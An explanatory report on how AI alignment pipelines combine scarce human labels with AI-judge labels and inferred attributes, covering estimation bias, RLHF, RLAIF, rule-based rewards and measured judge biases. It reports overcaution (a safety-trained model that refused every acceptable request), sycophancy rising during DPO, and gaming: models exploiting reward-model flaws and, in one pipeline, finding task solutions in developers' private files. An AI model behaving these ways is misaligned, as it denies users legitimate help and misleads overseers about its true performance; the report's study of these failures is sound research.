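# Composite Data in AI Alignment: Combining Scarce Human Labels with AI Feedback and Inferred Attributes

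## What are composite data?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend, and much of it depends on labels. A label might record which of two answers is better, whether a reply is correct, or whether a conversation was harmful. Developers use labels to train and test models and to monitor deployed ones. Careful human labeling is slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a small number of human labels and have an AI model label the rest. They often also use a classifier to guess attributes of users or texts that nobody recorded.

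A composite dataset has entries from sources of different reliability. The phrase is only a description, and other fields have other names for it. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "inference with predicted data" and lists fifty scientific examples, including causes of death that language models infer from caregivers' accounts and shipping containers that image models count in satellite photographs.

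Alignment data mix three ingredients. The first is the *trusted label*, which the analysis takes as the standard of correctness and which usually comes from a careful person or an expert. The analyst decides which labels to trust, and that decision may turn out to be a poor one. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that human labellers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol, and they treat the result as ground truth.

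An *AI label* is a label produced by a model instead of a person. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to assess outputs. For yes-or-no questions, sensitivity and specificity measure how good a judge is. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives it labels correctly (e.g. harmful conversations it flags), and specificity is the share of actual negatives it labels correctly (e.g. harmless conversations it lets pass). Both are necessary because a judge that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless. AI labels can also be scores or probabilities. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping only a model's most likely category can discard information about what a human coder would have chosen, even when the model's probabilities are not well calibrated.

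An *inferred attribute* is a property of a user, annotator or text that a model has guessed, such as age, gender or topic. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) distinguish between data that people provide, such as an age typed into a profile, data that a service observes, such as the posts someone liked or a phone's GPS coordinates, and data that a company infers from either, such as a probable interest in some product. An age on a profile may be false, but it was stated by a person, whereas an inferred age is only a classifier's guess.

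In symbols, n items have a trusted label Y. Another N items, usually far more, have only an AI label F. The analyst wants to know a quantity θ, such as the share of harmful conversations. A is an attribute and Â is its inferred version.

### Outcomes and grouping variables

A guessed value can be the outcome an analyst wants to measure, or a variable used to split the data into groups, select which items to look at, or explain the outcome in a regression. For example, the topic of a conversation is the outcome when an analyst estimates what share of traffic is medical, but a grouping variable when the analyst tests whether medical conversations go wrong more often than others.

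*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) is about LLM-labelled documents in social science. Experts code the outcome for only a subset of documents because it is expensive to measure, while the explanatory variables are available for every document. Analysts of AI systems often lack the grouping variable too, and have to infer it.

Salerno and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is known but the group is predicted. Florida's voter files record who voted, and researchers who want turnout by race often predict each voter's race from surname and address. A wrong outcome label miscounts a case within its own group, whereas a wrong attribute moves a correctly measured case into another group and distorts the estimates for both. These estimates can be off even when the predictions are highly accurate. In the Florida data, predictions from surnames alone were right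 96% of the time about who belonged to the category "Other", but the turnout estimate for that category was still 1.7 percentage points too low. Statisticians have studied predicted outcomes much more than predicted groups. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, remark that the literature on correcting AI predictions has paid little attention to grouping and explanatory variables.

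### Preference labels, reward models and DPO

In alignment training the outcome is often a *preference label*, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt a person or a model judged better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model named Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the answer with Ramaphosa.

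To get from comparisons to something a developer can optimize, the usual assumption is that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that people tend to choose the response with the higher one. The Bradley-Terry model makes this exact:

P(first preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would change no prediction. Comparisons can therefore show that one response is better than another, but not that either is good.

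Developers fit a *reward model* to preference labels so that it can score responses. They commonly start from a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to maximize the probability of the choices in the data under the formula above. They then train the language model they want to align to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that training without the penalty may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and fail to improve actual alignment.

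*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. The optimal language model under the penalized objective just described has a known form, which can be solved for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is β × log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the trained model gives the response, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put these scaled log ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the preference labels.

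Both methods, in their basic form, assume that all annotators share one set of rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the fitted rewards. One remedy multiplies r1 − r2 by a reliability number for each annotator. Other remedies let the rewards vary with the annotator's background, so the training data then include attributes too.

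### Bias, variance and coverage

An estimate can be wrong because of chance in the sample or because of a fault in the method. Suppose that 20% of the conversations on some service are harmful, and that people label random samples of 100 without error. Three samples might contain 17, 23 and 20 harmful conversations. Such results scatter around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points. *Variance*, the square of the standard deviation, measures this scatter. Now suppose a different labeller flags too many conversations, 26% on average. Its three samples might give 22, 29 and 27. These results also scatter, but around 26%, and the 6-point gap between the average estimate and the truth is *bias*.

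A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate that allows for the scatter. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard 95% interval for the average of n trusted labels as the estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the labels / n). For yes-or-no labels with a share p of yeses, the variance is p(1 − p), so the 100 human labels above give 20% plus or minus 7.8 points. The 95% means that if one drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the *coverage*.

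Because n sits under a square root, four times as many labels make the interval half as wide. Nothing in the formula refers to bias, so more labels do nothing about it. For the overeager labeller, more data make matters worse in one respect:

| Conversations labelled | Typical 95% interval | Intervals that contain the true 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% ± 8.6 points | about 7 in 10 |
| 400 | 26% ± 4.3 points | about 2 in 10 |
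| 10,000 | 26% ± 0.9 points | almost none |

This happened on a national scale in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, but by May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. In April its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A survey by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000 responses per wave, but its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

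The Facebook survey was wrong largely because of who answered it, whereas an AI labeller's errors are in the answers themselves, but collecting more data fixes neither problem. Bradley and colleagues also show why a small selection bias can cause a large error. The error of a survey average is the product of three things: the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it, the square root of the ratio of people left out to people included, and the standard deviation of the answers. If the population is a thousand times the size of the sample, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the correlation is just 0.01, the error is about 16 percentage points. Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation close to zero.

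AI labels are cheap enough that N can be enormous, so simply averaging them gives a very narrow interval. A *naive estimate* treats AI labels or inferred attributes as if they were trusted observations. Salerno and colleagues point out that such an estimate generally converges to the wrong quantity, even with infinite data.

### Labels as missing data

A composite dataset can be laid out as a table with one row per conversation. The column for F is full, while the column for Y has entries in n rows and blanks in the other N. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) add a column S, which is 1 in rows where Y is observed and 0 elsewhere. Analyzing the dataset is then a missing-data problem, and what matters most is why the Y values are missing. Statisticians have worked on such problems for decades, and *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026)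 credits Rubin with formalizing one of the key conditions in 1976.

If rows are chosen for human labelling at random, the missing labels are unrelated to what the conversations contain, and statisticians call them *missing completely at random*. If the chance of a human label depends only on information the analyst has for every row, the missing labels are confusingly called *missing at random*. This is common because teams like to send the hard cases to people; *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) gives the example of choosing the items on which AI predictions are most uncertain. The resulting sample is unrepresentative, but an analyst who knows each row's chance of being labelled can correct for this by giving more weight to rows that were unlikely to get a label. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* builds this into its design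 by requiring that researchers know every document's chance of expert labelling and that no chance is zero.

Labels are *missing not at random* when the chance of a label depends on Y itself, even after accounting for the other columns. This is probably the case for a team that reviews only the conversations users complained about. Song and colleagues found that under such selection every method they tried, including the ordinary average of the human labels, gave biased estimates, so leaving out the AI labels does not remove the bias.

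When a lottery picks the n rows to label, the average of Y over those rows is an unbiased estimate of θ, with an interval whose coverage is close to 95% once n is reasonably large. The average gap between F and Y in those rows is also an unbiased estimate of the average gap in the N unlabelled rows, however poor the AI labels are, provided the judge was not trained on the labelled rows. If it was, its errors will be smaller on those rows than on the others.

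Random selection does not guarantee that a particular sample is typical. A sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, and the interval accounts for this variance. An analyst usually can't verify afterwards that the selection was random. Song and colleagues call this assumption largely untestable in practice and advise relying on the study's design, so it helps to draw the sample deliberately and record how it was drawn.

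### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has logs of N = 20,000 chatbot conversations with the public and wants to know θ, the share that are harmful. The true share, which the company doesn't know, is 5%, or 1,000 conversations. An LLM judge labels all 20,000. Its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.92, so it flags 80 of every 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 8 of every 100 harmless ones. As a result, the apparent rate of harm is more than double the true rate.

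The company also draws n = 500 more conversations at random from the same traffic, and both people and the judge label them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose this sample matches the truth exactly, so people find 25 harmful conversations, or 5%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or 0.019. The human labels alone therefore give an estimate of 5% plus or minus 1.9 points, a range from 3.1% to 6.9%.

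## Where do alignment pipelines mix their sources of labels?

The company in the example had people label only 500 conversations because human labels are expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) estimated that comparing two summaries of a Reddit post cost $0.67 with a human annotator and $0.06 with GPT-4. The human figure is a labelling service's rate per word multiplied by the 304 words the annotator had to read. It excludes annotator training, and experts would charge more. Both prices are from 2023, so the elevenfold gap is only a rough guide today.

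The number of labels matters too, because *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes responses and then shifts towards the ones that score well, needs far more than people could supply. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA ran the general stage of reinforcement learning for its open model Nemotron 3.5 Super in batches of 8,192 responses. The first 120 steps therefore required scores for about a million responses, some of which could run to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or more.

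Even when people supply all the preference labels, a reward model produces the scores used in reinforcement learning. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that training on human feedback, which typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, is therefore already a step towards AI supervision.

Human labels also go out of date. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain that safety guidelines change as models and their users change, and that fixing old labels often means paying for new ones. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured responses to users at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is useless in other countries. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", so when the company later wanted models to explain their objections, the old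 labels still trained them to be evasive. When an AI produces the labels, developers can replace outdated ones by changing its instructions and running it again.

Some tasks need experts, whose time is scarce. One solution is for experts to build tasks with a test or a rubric (a list of grading criteria) that can score any number of attempts. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on five such datasets from the company Surge AI, including ones for professional charts and enterprise documents. Training on the software engineering dataset raised the model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%.

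Safety labelling also exposes people to harmful text. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to bait a model into producing it. AI labels reduce this exposure but don't end it. Bai and colleagues still used 42,496 prompts that people had written to elicit harm, and crowdworkers still compared responses for harmlessness when testing the models. They give efficiency, transparency and less evasive models as their reasons for using AI labels, so it is unclear how much sparing workers matters to developers.

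### Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness

Constitutional AI kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced them for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would often comply with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harm, most of them written by another model. It answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 (the "constitution"). The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

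The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model read both, along with a principle for comparing them, such as which was less harmful, and had to choose A or B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each option rather than its choice, so a 70% probability for A became a label of 0.7. In their experiments, these soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

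The researchers trained one reward model on 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so AI supplied 57% of the labels. They then used that reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both properties. However, Anthropic had collected the human labels under instructions that favored evasive replies, and for the final test it told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two harmless replies. Some of the advantage may therefore come from AI labels that fit the new instructions better, rather than from greater accuracy.

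No pair of responses in the training data had both a human and an AI label for harmlessness. In this report's notation, n is zero for that question, so the researchers could not use the training data to estimate how biased the AI labels were. The evidence on accuracy came from 438 test comparisons that the researchers wrote, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Large models that reasoned before answering were nearly as accurate on these comparisons as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But test comparisons written by researchers may be easier or harder than the training pairs.

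### Replacing human preferences with a model's

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google first published a more direct comparison. They took pairs of responses that people had already compared, had a model compare them again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They called training on the AI labels RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) and training on the human labels RLHF.

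The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose model. It received instructions, wrote an assessment of the two responses, and then gave probabilities for "1" and "2". The order of the responses affected its answers. When the researchers swapped the responses, it chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, compared with 56% for the smallest PaLM 2 model. The researchers therefore averaged the probabilities from both orders.

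People judged the final models on three tasks. For the first two, they compared the models' responses with those of a baseline model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. For the third, they rated each response as harmless or harmful, and they rated 64% of the baseline's responses harmless.

| Task | Measure | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Preferred to baseline | 71% | 73% |
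| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. Both methods beat the baseline partly because they produced longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates against the baseline fell to 59% and 61%, still about equal.

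Reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences than those trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, they agreed with new human labels 67.8% of the time, against 76.0%. For summaries, a simpler labelling prompt produced a reward model that agreed with people more often than one based on a more detailed prompt (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the summaries from the model trained using the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time. Agreement with people therefore seems to be a weak guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

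Lee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and AI labels. When they trained a reward model on both, the result beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. They pooled the labels without the corrections for AI error that later methods build into training, and they suggest that a much larger share of AI labels might have helped.

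"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also tested training without a reward model, with an LLM scoring each response from 1 to 10 instead. For summaries, raters preferred the resulting model 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small LLM's labels. Using an LLM judge's scores directly as rewards is now common.

### Written rules, a small gold set and an AI grader

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the labelling model to decide what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to enforce a detailed policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse and in what style. Their rule-based rewards work as follows:

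1. Researchers break the policy down into short statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains a brief apology or judgmental language. Rules define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request.
2. They label 518 responses by hand. With this *gold set*, they adjust the prompts of an LLM grader that estimates how likely each statement is to be true.
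3. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model writes four responses of different quality. If the right reaction is to refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. The ranking is known in advance because the researchers asked for the flaws, though automatic filters check that the responses really have them.
4. The researchers use these synthetic comparisons to decide how much each of the grader's estimates should count.

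In symbols, the reward for a response is

R = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where r comes from a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. The fitting procedure adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)) for every synthetic comparison. If the better response scores 3.0 and the worse one 2.4, the penalty is 0.4, and it disappears once the gap reaches 1. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, so a laptop can fit them in minutes, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

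The largest grader correctly judged 93.6% of the statements in the gold set, and the smallest only 43.8%. The researchers had tuned the prompts on the same 518 responses, so the graders' accuracy on new responses is probably lower.

For the final test, researchers on the team rated responses without knowing which model wrote them. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either of them is low.

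| Training data | Responses free of forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score counts a harmful response and a needless refusal as equally bad. Someone who worried mainly about harm would choose the model trained on human labels, which produced no forbidden content. That model was too cautious partly because of the examples the annotators had supplied. After the first training run, it refused every acceptable request in the test because the data contained too few refusals with low ratings. Mu and colleagues had to fix the dataset before they could make the comparison.

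### Who labels what now

Automatic checks now produce many of the labels. A program can run code against tests or check a maths answer against a known solution. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* calls reinforcement learning on such checks, or on rubrics, a standard stage of training.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in unusual detail. The developers first fine-tuned its reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, on about 2.3 million example responses. People wrote many of the prompts, including some 80,000 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but other models wrote the responses. Where they could, the developers kept only responses that passed an automatic check. For a set of Python problems, GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases used in that check. The developers also classified the data by topic, an inferred attribute,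 and used the results to remove or thin out irrelevant WildChat requests, such as those for images.

For the next stage, DPO, the developers made 200,000 preference labels without having a human or an AI compare responses. They had a strong model (Qwen 3 32B) and a much weaker one (Qwen 3 0.6B) answer every prompt, and labelled the strong model's answer as preferred. Some of these labels must be wrong, since weak models sometimes give the better answer. The developers hypothesized that a consistent gap in quality is more instructive than the quality of either response. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 67.8% to 75.1%, while one measure of instruction following fell by 2 points.

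For another version of Olmo 3, which doesn't write out long reasoning, the developers combined 125,000 of these strong-weak pairs with 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 from longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement, the tendency to side with the user, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter model during DPO. Training only on the strong-weak pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-judged pairs, so the source of a label can affect behaviour that nobody was trying to change.

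The last training stage for Olmo 3 Think was reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. Automatic checks supplied the rewards where a response could be verified, and an LLM judge scored the rest. People contributed mostly before training, when users and annotators wrote many of the prompts, and afterwards, when the developers tried out the trained models by hand in what they called "vibe tests".

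NVIDIA relies more on human preferences. The reward model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on human preference annotations from HelpSteer3, votes by visitors to a chatbot comparison site, and a synthetic safety dataset. This is close to the division of labour in Constitutional AI. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data for another model.

A reward model can become too weak for the model it trains. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), larger models increasingly exploited flaws in their reward model, particularly when it was smaller or less capable than they were. NVIDIA therefore built a new reward model from Ultra itself.

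In Nemotron 3.5 Super, human preferences reached the final model indirectly, through a reward model and then a "teacher" model, and either could distort them. NVIDIA first trained several specialist teachers, using code tests for coding rewards, an LLM judge to check answers in maths and science, and a reward model to score chat. The final model then learned from all the teachers by writing its own responses and having the appropriate teacher rate every token. The teacher trained on preferences handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

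| What needs a label | Olmo 3 Think | Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | Other models write them | Other models write most of them |
| Preference between two responses | Assumed from which model wrote each | Reward model |
| Correctness of maths answers | Automatic check | LLM judge with a reference answer |
| Correctness of code | Tests | Tests |
| Quality of open-ended chat | LLM judge | Reward model |
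| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents | No separate label described | Automatic check of the agent's actions (Ultra) |

Automatic checks can also produce wrong labels. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pipeline in which such checks and other verifiers score tasks in search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following. A server crash in the middle of a task would have given the model a zero for work it might have done correctly, so the developers discarded any group of attempts that included a crash. For a while, a misconfigured access token also let models find the solutions to tasks in the developers' private files, and passing a task that way doesn't show skill. NVIDIA's engineers guarded against a similar leak in Ultra's training by deleting each software project's later history, which contained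 the official fix.

Few developers publish this much. *K2-Horizon* notes that companies often release a model's weights but rarely the data and decisions behind it. Even well-documented pipelines have gaps. For example, NVIDIA mentions newly collected preference data for Nemotron 3.5 Super but doesn't say how much. Developers of closed models generally disclose less. Mu and colleagues report that the human safety labels in their comparison made up about 3% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the reward-model data, but these percentages don't show how many labels there were. For most deployed models, outsiders therefore can't tell how many human judgments went into training or how old they were.

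### Beyond training

Developers also mix sources of labels when they evaluate models. Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge and a dozen hand-inspected examples to choose which version of each model to test before paying people for ratings. Mu and colleagues supplemented their human ratings with scores from the same grader that had supplied the training reward. They acknowledge that this can produce correlated errors, because the grader will also give high scores in the test to a model that has learned to exploit its mistakes.

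After release, monitoring can work as in the running example. Inferred attributes can enter at any stage. Mu and colleagues, for instance, used a moderation model to find prompts relevant to safety, so its errors affected which prompts their chatbot was trained on. Audits that compare groups of users depend even more on inferred attributes, since a service often has only a predicted age for each user.

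| Stage | Trusted labels | AI labels and inferred attributes | What developers learn or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human preferences, hand-labelled gold sets | Preferences and scores from models, topics used to filter data | A reward model, then the behaviour of the language model |
| Evaluation | Human ratings of a sample of responses | An LLM judge's ratings of all responses | Win rates, accuracy, the share of safe responses |
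| Monitoring of use | Human review of a random sample of conversations | A judge's flag and a predicted topic for every conversation | The share θ of harmful conversations, overall or by topic |
| Group-level audits | Human labels and recorded attributes for a few users | Flags for all conversations, predicted attributes Â for all users | θ within each group, and the gap between groups |

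## What goes wrong when AI labels are counted as human labels?

An LLM judge can miss harmful conversations and can flag harmless ones. In the running example, it correctly flags a share θ × sensitivity of all conversations and wrongly flags a share (1 − θ)(1 − specificity). On average, the naive estimate is therefore

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity).

Subtracting θ gives the bias:

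p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) − θ(1 − sensitivity).

This is the share of false alarms minus the share of misses. N doesn't appear in it, so labelling more conversations cannot reduce the bias. For the company's 20,000 conversations, the expected counts are:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,520 | 17,480 | 19,000 |
| Total | 2,320 | 17,680 | 20,000 |

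The judge flags 11.6% of conversations when 5% are harmful. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 11.2% to 12.0%, far from the true 5%. An estimate from a random sample of 11 conversations labelled by people would typically be about as close to the truth as one from the 20,000 AI labels.

False alarms and misses cancel out at only one true rate of harm. Lee and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this rate is (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates, which is 29% for this judge. The judge overestimates harm if less than 29% of conversations are harmful and underestimates it if more are. Simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) fit this pattern. With equal sensitivity and specificity, naive confidence intervals missed the true rate far too often, except when that rate was 50%.

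Some real judges are much more lopsided. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLMs checking feedback on students' faulty programs accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. If half the feedback were valid, such a judge would accept more than 85% of it.

The naive estimate also changes less than the true rate does. For the company's judge, the formula simplifies to p = 0.08 + 0.72θ. The estimate would be 8% if no conversation were harmful, and if the true rate doubled from 5% to 10%, it would rise from 11.6% to 15.2%, an increase of less than a third.

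Pooling the human labels with the AI labels barely helps. People found 25 harmful conversations in their sample of 500, so the pooled estimate is (2,320 + 25) / 20,500, or 11.4%. The company would need 112,000 human labels to bring the pooled estimate within one point of the true rate. It would do better to use only the 500 human labels, which give an estimate of 5% plus or minus 1.9 points.

### High agreement can hide the problem

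Only 800 of the judge's 2,320 flags, about 34%, are correct. The company might miss this and trust its judge because the judge agrees with people on 91.4% of conversations. But harm is so rare that a program that never flagged anything would agree with people on 95%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

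A judge that flagged 11.6% of conversations at random would agree with people 84.6% of the time, so the company's judge has a kappa of only 0.44. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found similar gaps between agreement and kappa when they tested 21 judges for *Reliability without Validity*. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time but had a kappa of 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.88.

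### How a comparison can reverse

Developers often care less about a single rate than about which of two models is better. One might hope that the judge's bias cancels in a comparison, but it need not if the judge makes different errors on each model's answers. Suppose model A writes more persuasively than model B, so that the judge accepts more of A's right answers and also more of its wrong ones:

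| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly right | 70% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (right answers accepted) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity (wrong answers rejected) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Accepted and right | 66.5% | 67.5% |
| Accepted but wrong | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Score from the judge | 75.5% | 72.5% |

Model B is 5 points better than model A, but A scores 3 points higher. With 10,000 answers from each model, the margin of error on that 3-point difference would be only 1.2 points, so the wrong conclusion would look statistically significant.

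Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded exam answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for an uninformative judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler chose biology as an example of failure, so this result shows that reversals happen but doesn't establish how common they are.

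A judge's errors can depend on which model it is grading, because the judge shares some of that model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, since a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The inflation was often greater for models from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge had answered incorrectly.

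### Biases that researchers have measured

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the test set MT-Bench in 2023, found that LLM judges agreed well with people but were biased towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers (recounted in *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026).

JudgeBiasBench, from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tests for 12 biases. The researchers began with pairs of responses that people had already compared. For most of the biases, a model then rewrote both responses, adding a distracting feature such as length, confidence or a citation to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A second model checked these pairs and discarded any in which the better response no longer seemed better. Other tests swapped the order of the responses or claimed that most people preferred the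 worse one. This produced 4,504 test cases. The main measure is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong:

| Judge | Correct at first | Correct verdicts that turned wrong | After a change in length | After a change in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 45.8% |
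| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 52.8% |
| Prometheus-7B (trained to judge) | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 30.8% |

The measure doesn't count wrong verdicts that become correct, which makes the best judges look worse than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong but 291 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct, and its accuracy fell by 22 points.

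Zhou and colleagues also tested seven reward models. Two of them judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but the distractions reversed 11% of one model's correct judgments and 23% of the other's. Accuracy on ordinary data therefore doesn't show how easily a judge can be misled. This matters even more in training, because a model can learn to exploit its judge's biases.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran similar tests on five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024. They sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between the two runs. After this correction, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the 2024 judges.

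Judges' old preference for length has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five 2026 judges penalized the better answer when it was padded. Emotional language swayed judges about as much as in 2024. On factual questions, padding and emotional rewrites lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 97% to 84%. Some of this may be sound judgment, since a padded answer is arguably worse and the rewrites may have made answers less clear.

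Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. The two results are compatible because Norman and colleagues compared answers that differed naturally in length, while Lukassen and colleagues added padding.

Cheaper judges can reintroduce old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text; a typical 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much. All eight were sensitive to the order of the options, by up to 24 verdicts in 100. Rewriting the better answer in emotional language lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

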